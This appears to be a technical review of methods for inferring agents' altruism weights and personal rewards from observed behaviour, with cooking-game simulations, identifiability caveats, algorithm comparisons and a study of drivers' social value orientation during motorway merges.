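An error in how much Anna values each situation could not compensate for an error of δ in λ. The rank condition allows those values to shift only by a constant, but the error in λ adds δ times her partner's expected reward, which varies between situations.

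The observer cannot explain Anna's behaviour with both partners by setting λ to 0 instead of 0.5 and adjusting her own rewards. Passing onions would have to give her 1.5 points of enjoyment when she works with Ben and none when she works with Carla, but the model gives her a single reward function, which cannot depend on who her partner is.

Finally, the observer could be wrong about the partners' rewards. Doubling Anna's λ and halving Ben's and Carla's rewards would leave her behaviour unchanged but change theirs. If Ben prefers cooking to waiting by 2 points and β = 1, he cooks 88% of the time. If that preference were halved, he would cook only 73% of the time, and the observer can see that he cooks more often than that.

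### Exceptions to the theorem

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose Anna and Ben equally enjoy having the radio on, whatever they are doing, and each has a λ of −1. Each one's annoyance at the other's enjoyment exactly offsets their own pleasure in the music, so they behave as if neither cared about the radio. Adding Carla, with the same tastes and the same λ, does not change this. In general, adding the same amount to everyone's reward in some situation changes what agent i wants by 1 + λ_i times that amount. If every λ is −0.9, a tenth of the effect remains, so the observer could in principle detect it but would need a great deal of data. Estimates of what people want for themselves are therefore least reliable in very hostile groups.

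Another exception arises when Ben and Carla behave differently, as the rank condition requires, but have the same expected rewards in every situation. This would be a coincidence, but it is possible, although the proof assumes otherwise. The onion example worked because Ben and Carla gained different amounts. If their expected rewards are the same and both are selfish, the observer can lower Anna's λ and add the missing share of her partner's reward to her own, and this single change explains her behaviour with both of them. The same is true if nothing Anna does affects either partner's reward.

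An exact match is unlikely, but cooks who all want the soup served on time may come close to one. Suppose the observer can estimate, to within 0.2 points, how much passing an onion to each partner is worth to Anna. If the onion is worth 3 points to Ben and nothing to Carla, the two values differ by 3λ. The observer's estimate of that difference is off by at most 0.4, so the estimate of λ is accurate to within about 0.13. If the onion is worth 3 points to Ben and 2.5 to Carla, the values differ by only 0.5λ, and the same error can put the estimate of λ off by as much as 0.8. An altruist with a λ of 0.5 could then be assigned a λ of −0.3 and appear hostile.

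The proof also covers the three kinds of compensating error only one at a time, although a rival explanation could combine them. Having more equations than unknowns suggests that λ is usually identifiable when partners differ in both behaviour and interests, but it doesn't prove this for every case that satisfies the rank condition.

Checking the condition on real data is difficult too. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated probabilities can change the rank, so a matrix may pass the test only because of noise. Cao and colleagues suggest looking instead at how strongly the equations amplify such errors. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that an observer usually can't choose the agents either, and recommend Bayesian inference on whatever groups are available.

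Some gaps remain with any number of partners. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never fully identifiable if part of the situation changes regardless of what the agent does. The number of customers on a given evening might be an example. Anna may love busy evenings or dread them, but she can't make an evening busy, so her actions don't reveal which. The rank condition fails in such a kitchen, but λ may still be recoverable, because a feeling about something neither cook can influence doesn't affect what either of them does.

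An observer can also narrow the possibilities by assuming that rewards depend on only a few features. Rolland and colleagues show that the fewer the features, the easier the rewards are to identify. With a strong enough assumption, the observer may not need to see Anna with a second partner. If she passes onions when Ben's pot is empty and stops when it is full, the natural explanation is that she cares about Ben. If the rewards are unrestricted, though, she might simply enjoy passing onions towards empty pots. The observer can rule that out by assuming that her enjoyment doesn't depend on the pot, but if this assumption is wrong, the estimate of λ will be wrong too.

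### What the agents must know and feel

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. Suppose Anna's λ is 0.5 but she doesn't know that Carla has no use for onions. She believes that passing one is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, as it was with Ben, so she passes just as often. An observer who knows Carla's rewards will conclude that Anna is selfish and enjoys passing. Anna will stop once she learns the truth, though her preferences haven't changed. This error is most likely when people have just met, which is also when an experimenter who reassigns partners would be watching them.

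The model also gives Anna one λ for everyone, so it cannot represent affection for one partner or a grudge against another. Suppose an onion is worth 3 points to both Ben and Carla, and Anna acts as if passing one is worth 0.5 to her when it goes to Ben and −1 when it goes to Carla. No single λ can explain this, because both partners gain the same amount. A separate weight for each partner can explain it, but in more than one way. Anna may dislike the effort of passing (−1), be fond of Ben (a weight of 0.5) and be indifferent to Carla, since −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. Or she may enjoy passing (0.5), be indifferent to Ben and be hostile to Carla (a weight of −0.5), since 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.

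Situations in which the two partners' interests differ could separate these explanations, and there would be enough equations to do so, since three cooks would add only three more weights to estimate. But Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case. It also assumes that the weights stay the same over time, so we can't use it to distinguish a lasting grudge against Carla from a temporary bad mood.

### A common unit for different people's rewards

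The proofs assume that β is known and the same for everyone. Using the wrong shared value would do little harm by itself, because the observer can compensate by rescaling all the rewards, which leaves every λ unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates β and the rewards together, but only for zero-sum games.

Differences in β between people matter more. Suppose Ben and Carla are selfish and choose half as consistently as Anna does. An observer who believes all three are equally consistent will mistake Ben and Carla's carelessness for weak preferences and estimate their rewards at half their true size. To explain how much Anna does for them, the observer will estimate her λ at twice its true value, for example as 0.5 instead of 0.25.

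The altruism weight compares Anna's points with Ben's, and in this example those points share a unit only because we assume that Anna and Ben have the same β. Money provides a rough common unit in the laboratory, but an observer watching people in kitchens or on motorways has none. If Ben chooses haphazardly because he is tired, Anna will seem more altruistic towards him than she is.

### Equilibrium, and whether there is only one

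The theorem also assumes that each group has settled into a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which everyone responds noisily but sensibly to how the others actually behave. People who have just changed partners may not have reached this equilibrium. If Anna keeps passing onions to Carla for a week out of habit, the observer will again conclude that she enjoys it. Discarding the first few shifts with each new partner would help, but would leave less data.

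A good fit to a QRE is weak evidence that people are playing one, unless the observer fixed the form of their errors in advance. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the general concept can fit any distribution of behaviour in any one-shot game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. The noisy-rational rule makes testable predictions because it specifies exactly how mistakes become rarer as they lose the player more payoff. Recovering λ depends on that specification being roughly right, and there is also the deeper problem that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from irrationality.

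Villin and Dimitrakakis state that each reward function has only one QRE, which is false for games in general. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995), where they proved that a QRE always exists. Their uniqueness result covers only the limit as errors shrink towards zero, where the theory selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. (In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.) This result doesn't rule out several QREs at a given level of error.

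A simple game shows this. Two cooks each choose the left or right side of the kitchen, and each gets 1 point if they choose the same side. If Ben chooses left with probability p, left is worth p to Anna and right is worth 1 − p, so her probability of choosing left is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (2p − 1)))

In equilibrium, both cooks have the same p, and putting it into this formula gives the same p back. When β is 2 or less, the only solution is p = 50%. At β = 4 there are three solutions, at about 2%, 50% and 98%. The same rewards can therefore lead the cooks to settle on the left, settle on the right, or never coordinate. The game also fits Villin and Dimitrakakis's model if the point arrives one step later, when the situation includes whether the cooks are on the same side. The threshold for β then rises from 2 to 2/γ.

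The published version of their paper supports the uniqueness claim by citing *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021), which proves it for a class of competitive games related to zero-sum ones. Most kitchens are not in that class. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives another sufficient condition, which is that choices are noisy enough. A game with only one Nash equilibrium can still have several QREs. Harris, McCallum and Harré, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, found several in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

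*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* can rely on a unique quantal response equilibrium (QRE) because they study two-player zero-sum games. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, both players in such a game have a λ of −1, and an observer can't fully recover what each player wants for themselves.

Theorem 1 and the results leading up to it don't require the equilibrium to be unique. They describe which rewards are consistent with the policies the observer has seen, so they only require each group's data to come from one equilibrium. Mixing data from several equilibria can mislead the observer. If Anna and Ben both work on the left in the morning and on the right in the afternoon, each of them is on the left half the time. An observer who pools the whole day's data and treats their choices as independent will conclude that they don't care whether they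 are on the same side.

Uniqueness does matter when predicting behaviour from rewards. One of Villin and Dimitrakakis's two algorithms computes an equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and compares it with the data. If it finds the equilibrium on the left but the cooks have settled on the right, it will give each of their choices a probability of 2% and may reject the correct rewards. A machine that uses the recovered rewards to predict how Anna will work with someone new has the same problem, because the rewards don't determine which equilibrium the new pair will reach.

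## Algorithms that recover altruism and personal goals together

Theorem 1 applies to an observer who knows every agent's exact policy, but a real observer has only a recording, in which Anna may have met one situation a hundred times and another never. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore developed two algorithms that take recordings of one or more groups and produce a posterior over everyone's intrinsic rewards and altruism weights. An observer can list candidate values for a single λ, but three cooks in the simulated kitchen have 51,300 intrinsic rewards and three altruism weights between them, so the algorithms have to search for plausible combinations instead.

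### Scoring rewards against the recording

The direct reward posterior (DRP) is the more conventional of the two algorithms. It works as follows:

1. Propose an intrinsic reward for every agent, situation and action, and a λ for every agent.
2. Draw a value of β from the prior, and compute the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) that each group would reach with these rewards and weights.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are in that equilibrium.
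4. Change the proposal slightly in the direction that makes it more probable given the recording and the prior, add a little random noise, and return to step 2.

The probability of a proposal is

posterior ∝ prior × product, over all recorded steps, of the probability of the recorded actions in the QRE

The noise keeps the search from settling on a single explanation. The search spends more time near the more probable explanations, so the proposals it passes through after an initial warm-up serve as samples from the posterior. If Anna cares about Ben in half of the samples and merely enjoys passing onions in the other half, the observer knows that the recording isn't enough to tell which is true.

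Step 2 takes most of the time because the algorithm has to keep adjusting both cooks' policies until neither needs to change, and repeat this after every small change to the rewards. DRP also relies on the cooks having reached a QRE.

### Working back from the policies

Villin and Dimitrakakis prefer their other algorithm, the policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP), which never computes an equilibrium. It begins by estimating what each agent does, without asking why. If Anna passed an onion 62 times in 100 chances, for example, her true rate is probably between 53% and 71%. The algorithm draws many complete sets of policies that fit each group's recording. It then searches for rewards and altruism weights under which those policies are nearly optimal, scoring each candidate by

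prior × exp(−c × gap)

The gap measures how far the policies are from an equilibrium under the candidate rewards, and c sets how heavily a gap counts against them. (An exact calculation would also divide by a constant that differs between policies. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulations it usually varied by no more than 20%, so they ignore the differences.)

They tried two ways of measuring the gap. The QRE imitation gap (QIG) is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

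QIG = max over agents i, and over new policies for i, of Σ_s [V_i(s) with the new policy − V_i(s) with the current one]

V_i(s) is the value of situation s to agent i, including the bonus for varied behaviour.

The policy stability gap (PSG) compares what each agent does with what the noisy-rational rule would predict:

σ_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q_i(s, a))

PSG = max over agents i of Σ_s KL(π_i(· | s) ‖ σ_i(· | s))

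Q_i(s, a) is the value to agent i of taking action a now if all agents then follow their current policies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π × log(π/σ), which is zero when π and σ match and grows as they differ more.

Suppose Anna passes onions 62% of the time and β = 1. If a candidate explanation makes passing worth 0.5 to her, the rule predicts 62% and the PSG is zero. If another makes it worth −1, the rule predicts 27% and the PSG is 0.27. With c = 10, this second candidate's score is multiplied by exp(−2.7), or about one fifteenth. The QIG is also 0.27, because Anna would be that much better off if she passed less often. For a single decision with β = 1, the two measures are always equal. Over a longer period they can differ, because the QIG allows Anna to change her whole plan, while the PSG checks one situation at a time with her later behaviour fixed.

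The PSG takes little computation because, when all the policies are fixed, the values follow from a set of linear equations and the algorithm has nothing to optimise. For the QIG, it must find the best plan for each agent against the others, and DRP must find plans for all the agents that are best responses to each other. In the 3-player games described below, Villin and Dimitrakakis report average computing times of 384 seconds for PORP with the PSG, 684 seconds for PORP with the QIG and 6,200 seconds for DRP.

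The PSG adds up the differences over every situation, including those that never occur in the recording. In the kitchen experiment, the policy estimate for those situations stays close to equal probabilities for all actions, so the algorithm looks for rewards that would make the cook indifferent there. If Anna's pot never caught fire during the recording, the algorithm would tend to infer that she doesn't care what she does about a fire.

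### The starting beliefs

Both algorithms start with every λ between −5 and 5 equally likely. They limit intrinsic rewards to between 0 and 1, and their prior for these rewards is a bell curve centred on the agent having no preference between actions. PORP also starts with the estimate that each agent chooses all actions equally often. The prior for β is an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1.

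That mean is the value Villin and Dimitrakakis used to generate behaviour in their random games. The match seems to have helped little, because DRP and PORP with the PSG estimated intrinsic rewards about as well when every value of β was equally likely at the start. The reported value of 0.1 is probably 1/β, which would make β = 10 in the usual notation. If β = 0.1 multiplied the values as in the formulas, one extra point would raise the odds of an action by only about 11%, and the agents would behave almost at random, but the prior is supposed to describe confident agents with occasional lapses.

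The prior on rewards matters much more. Both algorithms estimated altruism and intrinsic rewards poorly when this prior was very narrow or very wide. With an almost flat prior, their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. An observer of real people would have to choose the prior's width without knowing the true rewards.

### Tests in random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis first tested the algorithms in games with randomly generated rules, each with 512 situations, 5 actions and 3 players. The players were drawn from four agents, so there were four possible groups of three. They drew each agent's λ at random from −5 to 5 and gave the agent an intrinsic reward of 1 for some random combinations of situation and action and 0 for the rest. Each algorithm received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided equally between the four. The results are averages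 over 10 random seeds.

For comparison, they adapted two existing algorithms to include an altruism weight. Multi-agent marginal Q-learning (MAMQL) learns the value of each action to an agent, averaged over the other agents' likely actions, and works out rewards from those values. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced the other, here called MAAIRL, for large games whose rules the observer doesn't know. It trains one model to distinguish recorded behaviour from simulated behaviour, and a second to simulate behaviour that the first can't distinguish from the recordings. The first model contains the reward function. Both algorithms received the true β but recordings of only one group.

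The table shows the mean squared error in λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Algorithm | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| PORP with QIG | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

If random guessing means picking any value between −5 and 5, always answering λ = 0 would score 0.5. MAMQL and MAAIRL were therefore worse than an observer who assumed that everyone was selfish, and PORP with the QIG was only slightly better, even with four groups. On the same assumption, the best score, 0.024, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in λ. That is small on a scale from −5 to 5, but it could make a selfish person seem to value others' rewards more than half as much as her own. Most of the students in Stanley and colleagues' experiment would have been within 0.6 of zero.

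DRP's score with one group is the most surprising figure in the table. Three agents in one group give 7,680 equations and 9,219 unknowns, so their behaviour alone should not be enough to determine λ. Yet DRP scored 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. Given the standard errors (0.008 and 0.007), the extra groups may have made no difference.

The limits on rewards probably supplied the missing information. Every true reward was either 0 or 1, and the algorithm considered only values from 0 to 1. Potential shaping changes the rewards in many situations, and in these games almost any such change would push some below 0 or above 1. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, whose proof doesn't use such limits. Like an assumption that rewards depend on only a few features, the limits can stand in for a second group. With real people, though, nobody knows the limits in advance, and there is no reason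 why their wants should lie exactly at the ends of the permitted range.

PORP with the PSG had the same single-group recordings as DRP, but its error was six times as large. The recordings evidently contained more information about λ than PORP extracted, so a shortage of groups can't fully explain its poor score.

Observing several groups mattered more in a second set of games, which had 16 situations and 4 players drawn from 6 agents, making 15 different groups possible. Villin and Dimitrakakis found it extremely difficult to infer altruism and intrinsic rewards from one group, but observing five groups helped substantially. Adding still more groups involved a trade-off, because the total number of recordings was fixed and each group therefore had fewer.

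DRP did less well in these games, and its estimates got worse as the number of recordings increased. More data should normally improve a Bayesian estimate, so something was wrong with either the model or the search. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that equilibria are harder to fit to larger datasets. Another possible cause is that DRP keeps drawing β from the prior instead of learning it from the recording, although a single β produced all of the behaviour. This mismatch can distort the rewards more as the amount of data increases. The algorithm may also have computed a different equilibrium from the one the agents were playing.

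### A machine among hostile cooks

A second experiment tested whether a machine could act on what it had inferred. Three simulated cooks worked in pairs to make and deliver tomato soup. Cook 1 earned a point for delivering soup, cook 3 for cooking it, and cook 2 for both. Villin and Dimitrakakis drew each cook's λ from between −0.25 and 0, so they were all selfish or mildly hostile. The algorithms received 1,000 recordings, each 1,000 steps long, either all from cooks 1 and 2 or divided between the three possible pairs.

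A machine then replaced cook 1 or cook 2. When it replaced cook 1, it pursued

inferred reward of cook 1 + λ_AI × inferred reward of cook 2

while cook 2 pursued her own true intrinsic reward. The experimenters varied λ_AI from −8 to 8 and compared how well the remaining cook did with how well she would have done beside a machine that knew everyone's true rewards. They ran the experiment with five random seeds. DRP and the QIG were too slow to include, so we don't know whether DRP would again have managed with a single group.

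| Algorithm | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in partner's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PORP with PSG, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the cooks' behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

With recordings of all three pairs, the machine affected its partner's welfare almost exactly as intended at every setting of λ_AI, although it had never seen a cook behave altruistically. With recordings of one pair, PORP's error in λ was about the same as MAMQL's, and its welfare error was somewhat smaller. So most of PORP's advantage over MAMQL in the kitchen came from the recordings of the other pairs, which MAMQL was not given. The comparison with copying is less informative, because a machine that copies a cook behaves the same way whatever λ_AI is, so it is bound to be wrong at most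 settings.

The error of 0.008 in λ is less impressive than it looks. If random guessing again means picking a value between −5 and 5, then 0.008 corresponds to a typical error of at least 0.26, which is more than the whole range from which the cooks' weights came. Assuming that all three cooks were selfish would have given an error of about 0.0025 or less. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm learned what the cooks wanted for themselves, which the machine needed to help them, but it doesn't show that the algorithm can distinguish a mildly hostile cook from a selfish one.

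### How a machine told to be kind can do harm

With the rewards MAMQL inferred, raising λ_AI did not improve the remaining cook's welfare and sometimes reduced it. Villin and Dimitrakakis conclude that a machine tuned to be kind may act as an adversary if it hasn't separated altruism from intrinsic rewards.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a λ of −0.5 towards the other, and an algorithm mistakes all of this hostility for personal goals. It will infer that Anna wants r_A − 0.5 × r_B for herself and that Ben wants r_B − 0.5 × r_A. A machine then takes Anna's place, and its designer sets λ_AI to 0.3 so that it will be moderately considerate towards Ben. It pursues

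(r_A − 0.5 × r_B) + 0.3 × (r_B − 0.5 × r_A) = 0.85 × r_A − 0.2 × r_B

The machine therefore gives Ben's true reward a negative weight, and will block his way to the pot if it loses little reward by doing so. It has adopted Anna's hostility as if it were one of her tastes, and the designer's setting was too low to cancel that hostility.

Raising λ_AI above 0.5 would solve this particular problem. In the simulated kitchen no cook had a λ below −0.25, so inherited hostility can't explain why MAMQL's machine failed to help at much higher values of λ_AI. Errors about what the cooks wanted must have contributed. Suppose a cook often waits beside the pot for the soup, and the algorithm infers that she likes standing there. A machine designed to help her might leave the pot empty so that she could go on waiting, and the higher its λ_AI, the more it would give up to do so.

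Such an error can go unnoticed while the algorithm is only explaining recorded behaviour, because the extra terms that potential shaping adds to the rewards cancel as long as each cook's partner behaves as before. But a machine that replaces one of the cooks and acts differently changes which situations follow which. The terms then no longer cancel, and the wrong rewards favour different actions from the true ones. The machine may therefore be unhelpful even if the inferred rewards fit the recording well.

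### From simulated cooks to real ones

Villin and Dimitrakakis used no human data. They generated all the behaviour from quantal response equilibria, so the experiments show that the algorithms can recover altruism and personal goals when behaviour follows that model, but not how they would perform with a cook who is angry in the afternoon, prefers Ben to Carla or helps out of habit. PORP doesn't require an exact equilibrium, so it should tolerate some departures, but Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that both gap measures may describe human irrationality poorly. Even in simulation, inference became difficult when agents were very erratic. It was also difficult when they were almost perfectly consistent, because someone who always takes her favourite option gives no indication of how strongly she prefers it.

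Both algorithms also need the probability of every next situation after every combination of actions. The rules of a small simulated kitchen supply these probabilities, but nobody has them for a real kitchen, let alone a motorway. The kitchen with 3,420 situations was the largest that fitted into the graphics processor's memory, and an extra pot or a third cook working at the same time would multiply that number. Larger settings would need neural networks to approximate the values, which Villin and Dimitrakakis leave to later work.

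The recordings were also long. At one step per second, a thousand recordings of 1,000 steps each would take about 278 hours, and real cooks' moods and friendships would probably change in that time. A machine that had to start helping sooner would need a measure of how uncertain its estimate was. The posterior is meant to provide this, but the scores measure only how close the estimates came to the truth, not whether the posterior showed more uncertainty when the estimates were wrong.

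### Teammates who have to learn about each other

An earlier algorithm, from *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023), does not assume that agents know each other's rewards. It starts from a list of possible profiles, such as a teammate who cares only about her own tasks or one who cares only about helping. It replays the recording and uses Bayes' rule to estimate, at each step, which profile each agent would have attributed to the other by then. It then infers the agents' rewards one at a time, using that agent's changing beliefs to simulate the teammate. An observer using this approach could consider that Anna may be passing onions to Carla only because she hasn't yet learned that Carla has no use for them.

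Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 recordings of 25 steps from a simulated rescue team, in which an explorer searches for victims and a medic treats them and can call the explorer over for help. The explorer's true reward gave a weight of 0.25 to approaching the medic after a call, the closest thing in the experiment to a social preference. Given the medic's true rewards, the algorithm estimated this weight at 0.01. When it had to select the medic's profile from a list containing the true profile, its opposite and random behaviour, the estimate was 0.62. With a list that did not contain the true profile, the estimate was 0.26.

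The rewards inferred in all three conditions produced behaviour similar to the recordings, so the algorithm was much better at reproducing what the explorer did than at measuring how much the explorer wanted to help. The near-perfect 0.26 may well be luck, since the estimate was much worse when the algorithm had better information. In a fourth condition, in which the algorithm always assumed that the teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the weights never settled. Wu and colleagues stress how much depends on the choice of profiles. They also ran a test in which the teammates did have to learn about each other, but compared only behaviour in that test, not the inferred weights.

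An algorithm can also learn to predict a partner's behaviour without learning how much the partner cares about others. The simulated agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) estimate their partner's bias towards cooperating as they play. When the partner gave a weight of 0.1 to the other player's interests, the estimated bias became negative because the partner kept refusing to cooperate. The estimate predicted the partner's behaviour correctly, but anyone who read it as an altruism weight would conclude that the partner was hostile, when it cared slightly about the other player.

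### Learning without the rules of the game

The need to know every transition probability may be the easiest of these limitations to remove. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) infers a separate reward function for each agent from a fixed set of recordings, without using those probabilities or running further trials in the environment. The algorithm learns features that describe each situation, and how much of each feature an agent can expect in future after each possible action, averaged over what the other agents usually do. It then finds weights on these features that make the recorded actions look better than the alternatives. It also handles continuous movement, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis's algorithms need a list of separate situations and actions.

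In three simulated games with discrete actions, the new algorithm's inferred rewards correlated better with the true rewards than those of MAMQL and MAAIRL did. In one of these games, two agents had identical goals, but MAMQL inferred markedly different rewards for them, and high rewards where the true reward was low. This is independent evidence that MAMQL can infer agents' goals incorrectly. With continuous movement, the correlation between the new algorithm's inferred rewards and the true ones was 0.83 in the cooperative game, but only 0.34 for the agent tasked with obstructing the other in a competitive game.

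Zhang and colleagues look for rewards compatible with the behaviour, without claiming to find the true ones, and do not estimate an altruism weight. An agent's reward can depend on where everyone is, so the same function can include both concern for a partner and personal advantage. This makes these motives hard to separate in their most realistic data, recordings of five pairs of mice that got a reward only when both went to the same place. In each pair, one mouse tended to lead and the other to follow. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own location, while the followers' inferred rewards rose sharply when they were close to their partner. The followers may have liked company, or they may have stayed close because that was how they got fed. Pairing a follower with a mouse that doesn't lead it to food would help distinguish these motives.

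## Estimating drivers' social preferences in real time

A self-driving car beside a slip road may have five seconds before somebody has to give way, so it can't wait for hours of recordings. It can work faster if its designers settle in advance what drivers want for themselves, because it then has to infer only one number for each driver, the weight she gives to the other car's reward. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) began this line of research. It expressed the weight as a social value orientation (SVO) angle, which is 0° for a selfish driver and 45° for one who weights both cars' rewards equally.

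They wanted to keep automated cars from driving too cautiously. A car that can't predict which drivers will yield has to wait for a clear road, and in heavy traffic the road may never clear. Their example, Waymo's difficulty with left turns, is out of date, since Waymo now runs a paid driverless taxi service in several US cities. Predicting who will yield is still useful, but it is less clear that the angle used to make the prediction measures a social preference.

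### From a path to an angle

The method first uses inverse reinforcement learning on recorded traffic to learn what drivers want, such as making progress, avoiding delay, driving smoothly and keeping a distance from other cars. On the road, the automated car then repeats a loop:

1. Observe where all the cars are and how they are moving.
2. For each candidate angle, predict the path the other driver would have taken, compare it with her actual path, and update the estimate of her angle.
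3. Choose an angle for the automated car itself.
4. Compute a path for every car, on the assumption that each driver does what is best by her own angle, given what the others do.
5. Carry out the automated car's part of the plan and start again.

In an invented example of the update, a selfish driver would travel 40 metres in two seconds and a driver at 45° would travel 36 metres. The real driver travels 37 metres. If predictions are typically off by 2 metres, each angle gets a score of exp(−error² / (2 × 2²)), which is 0.32 for the selfish driver and 0.88 for the one at 45°. An observer who had thought the two equally likely would now give 45° a probability of 73%. Schwarting and colleagues also describe an alternative score, based on how far the observed path falls short of the best path for each angle.

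The predictions require solving a game, because whether the automated car should move over depends on whether the other driver will brake, and she may brake only if it moves over. Schwarting and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium. Revising each car's plan in turn in response to the others could take too long on the road, so they combine the conditions for every driver's best path into a single problem, which a standard solver can handle along with the safety constraints. The solver searches only near its starting point, so it may find an equilibrium in which the other driver yields and miss one in which she doesn't.

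### The test on 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101, taken from the public NGSIM dataset. The table shows the mean squared error in the predicted positions, relative to a baseline in which each driver plans her own path and treats the other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| How the method modelled the drivers | Relative squared error |
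|---|---|
| Planning around moving obstacles (baseline) | 1.0 |
| Responding to each other, all selfish | 0.947 |
| Responding to each other, best fixed angle for the merge | 0.821 |
| Responding to each other, angle estimated continually | 0.753 |

The main result is a 25% reduction in squared error, which means the predicted positions are typically about 13% closer to the real ones. About 5 of the 25 percentage points come from modelling drivers as selfish but responsive to each other. Using a fixed angle for each merge adds about 13 points, and continually updating the angle adds another 7.

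Most of the benefit of SVO therefore comes from an angle that stays the same throughout a merge, as it should if it describes the driver. But a merge lasts only seconds, and the method chooses a new angle for each one. A good fit could also reflect something particular to that merge, such as an unusually large gap or a driver who was late for work. Schwarting and colleagues also learned the rewards from NGSIM, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on other roads.

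### Why the cars must affect each other

A driver's angle influences what she does only if her actions change the other driver's reward. Suppose no other car is near and braking would lower her own reward by 1 point. Braking is worth −1 to her if her angle is 0°, and −0.17 if it is 80°, where her own reward has a weight of only 0.17. She keeps her speed in both cases, so an observer cannot infer her angle from her path.

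If a car beside her would gain 3 points from the gap, braking is still worth −1 at 0° but is worth −0.17 + 0.98 × 3 ≈ 2.8 at 80°, so the two angles now predict different paths. An emergency would be less informative, even though the cars affect each other strongly, because a selfish driver also brakes to avoid being hit.

Schwarting and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated driver whose true angle was 80°. While the cars were far apart, the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. It quickly approached 80° as the automated car neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other. After the merge, the uncertainty grew again and the estimate drifted away from 80°, although the simulated driver's preference had not changed.

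### A preference that changes in three seconds

In one of the real merges, the driver already in the lane seemed selfish after two seconds, when she left too little room for the merging car. By the fifth second she had dropped back, and her estimated angle had become more prosocial. Once the other car had merged, she closed the gap and the estimate returned to selfish.

This is hard to reconcile with what psychologists mean by SVO. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues say the central premise of the slider measure is that SVO is a stable trait, and they found fairly steady scores over six months. MIT News likewise presented the driving research as a way to classify other drivers' "social personalities".

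The return to selfishness may mean little, since the simulated driver's estimate also drifted once the cars stopped affecting each other. That doesn't explain the earlier change, but she may not have noticed the merging car at first, or the stakes may have changed. Suppose her λ is always 0.3, an angle of about 17°. At first, opening a gap loses her 2 points and gives the other driver 4, which is worth −2 + 0.3 × 4 = −0.8 to her, so she refuses. Then he nears the end of his lane and would have to stop, so the same gap gives him 10 points. It is now worth −2 + 0.3 × 10 = 1 to her, and she yields. A method given the exact stakes could explain both decisions with a single angle. One that underestimated how much the stakes had changed would estimate a larger angle for the second decision, as if she had become kinder.

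The estimates also depended on the driver's role. Merging drivers were more likely than other drivers to appear competitive (p < 0.002). But everyone on a motorway has had to merge onto it, so unless this slip road attracted unusually competitive people, the difference must come from the situation or from how the model represents it.

An omission from the learned rewards could produce the same result. Suppose that, under these rewards, a merging driver who pushes in loses 1 point through discomfort and risk, and the driver behind her loses 3. She would do so only if her λ were below −1/3 (an angle below about −18°). But suppose the rewards leave out 2 points she gains by not having to stop at the end of the slip road. Pushing in is then worth 1 − 3λ to her, so she would do it with any λ below 1/3. A mildly considerate driver could therefore be classed as competitive.

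The same applies to differences between people. The loop fixes the rewards in advance and adjusts only the angle, so any unusual fear, hurry or inattention is attributed to the angle. If the rewards omit fear of a crash, the frightened driver described at the beginning, who cares nothing for the other driver, would get a λ of 0.2 and an angle of 11°. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises a related objection, that a single SVO value doesn't distinguish reckless drivers, who care little about themselves or others, from selfish ones. It adds that a driver usually can't know where another is heading, so she can realistically care only about what she can infer, such as his safety and comfort.

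On this evidence, the continually updated angle is best seen as a summary of how someone is driving at the moment, which may include some real concern for others. It is enough to predict the next few seconds, and does so better than a fixed angle, judging by the 92 merges, but it doesn't justify using the same estimate at the next junction or treating the driver as a hostile person. Schwarting and colleagues themselves suggest that an automated car could change its own angle with the situation, for example by becoming more competitive when it merges.

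### Better predictions with a less certain meaning

*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) noted that the field still lacked a measure of social preference that worked across driving scenarios. Later studies have done more to improve predictions than to clarify the meaning of the angle used to represent social preference.

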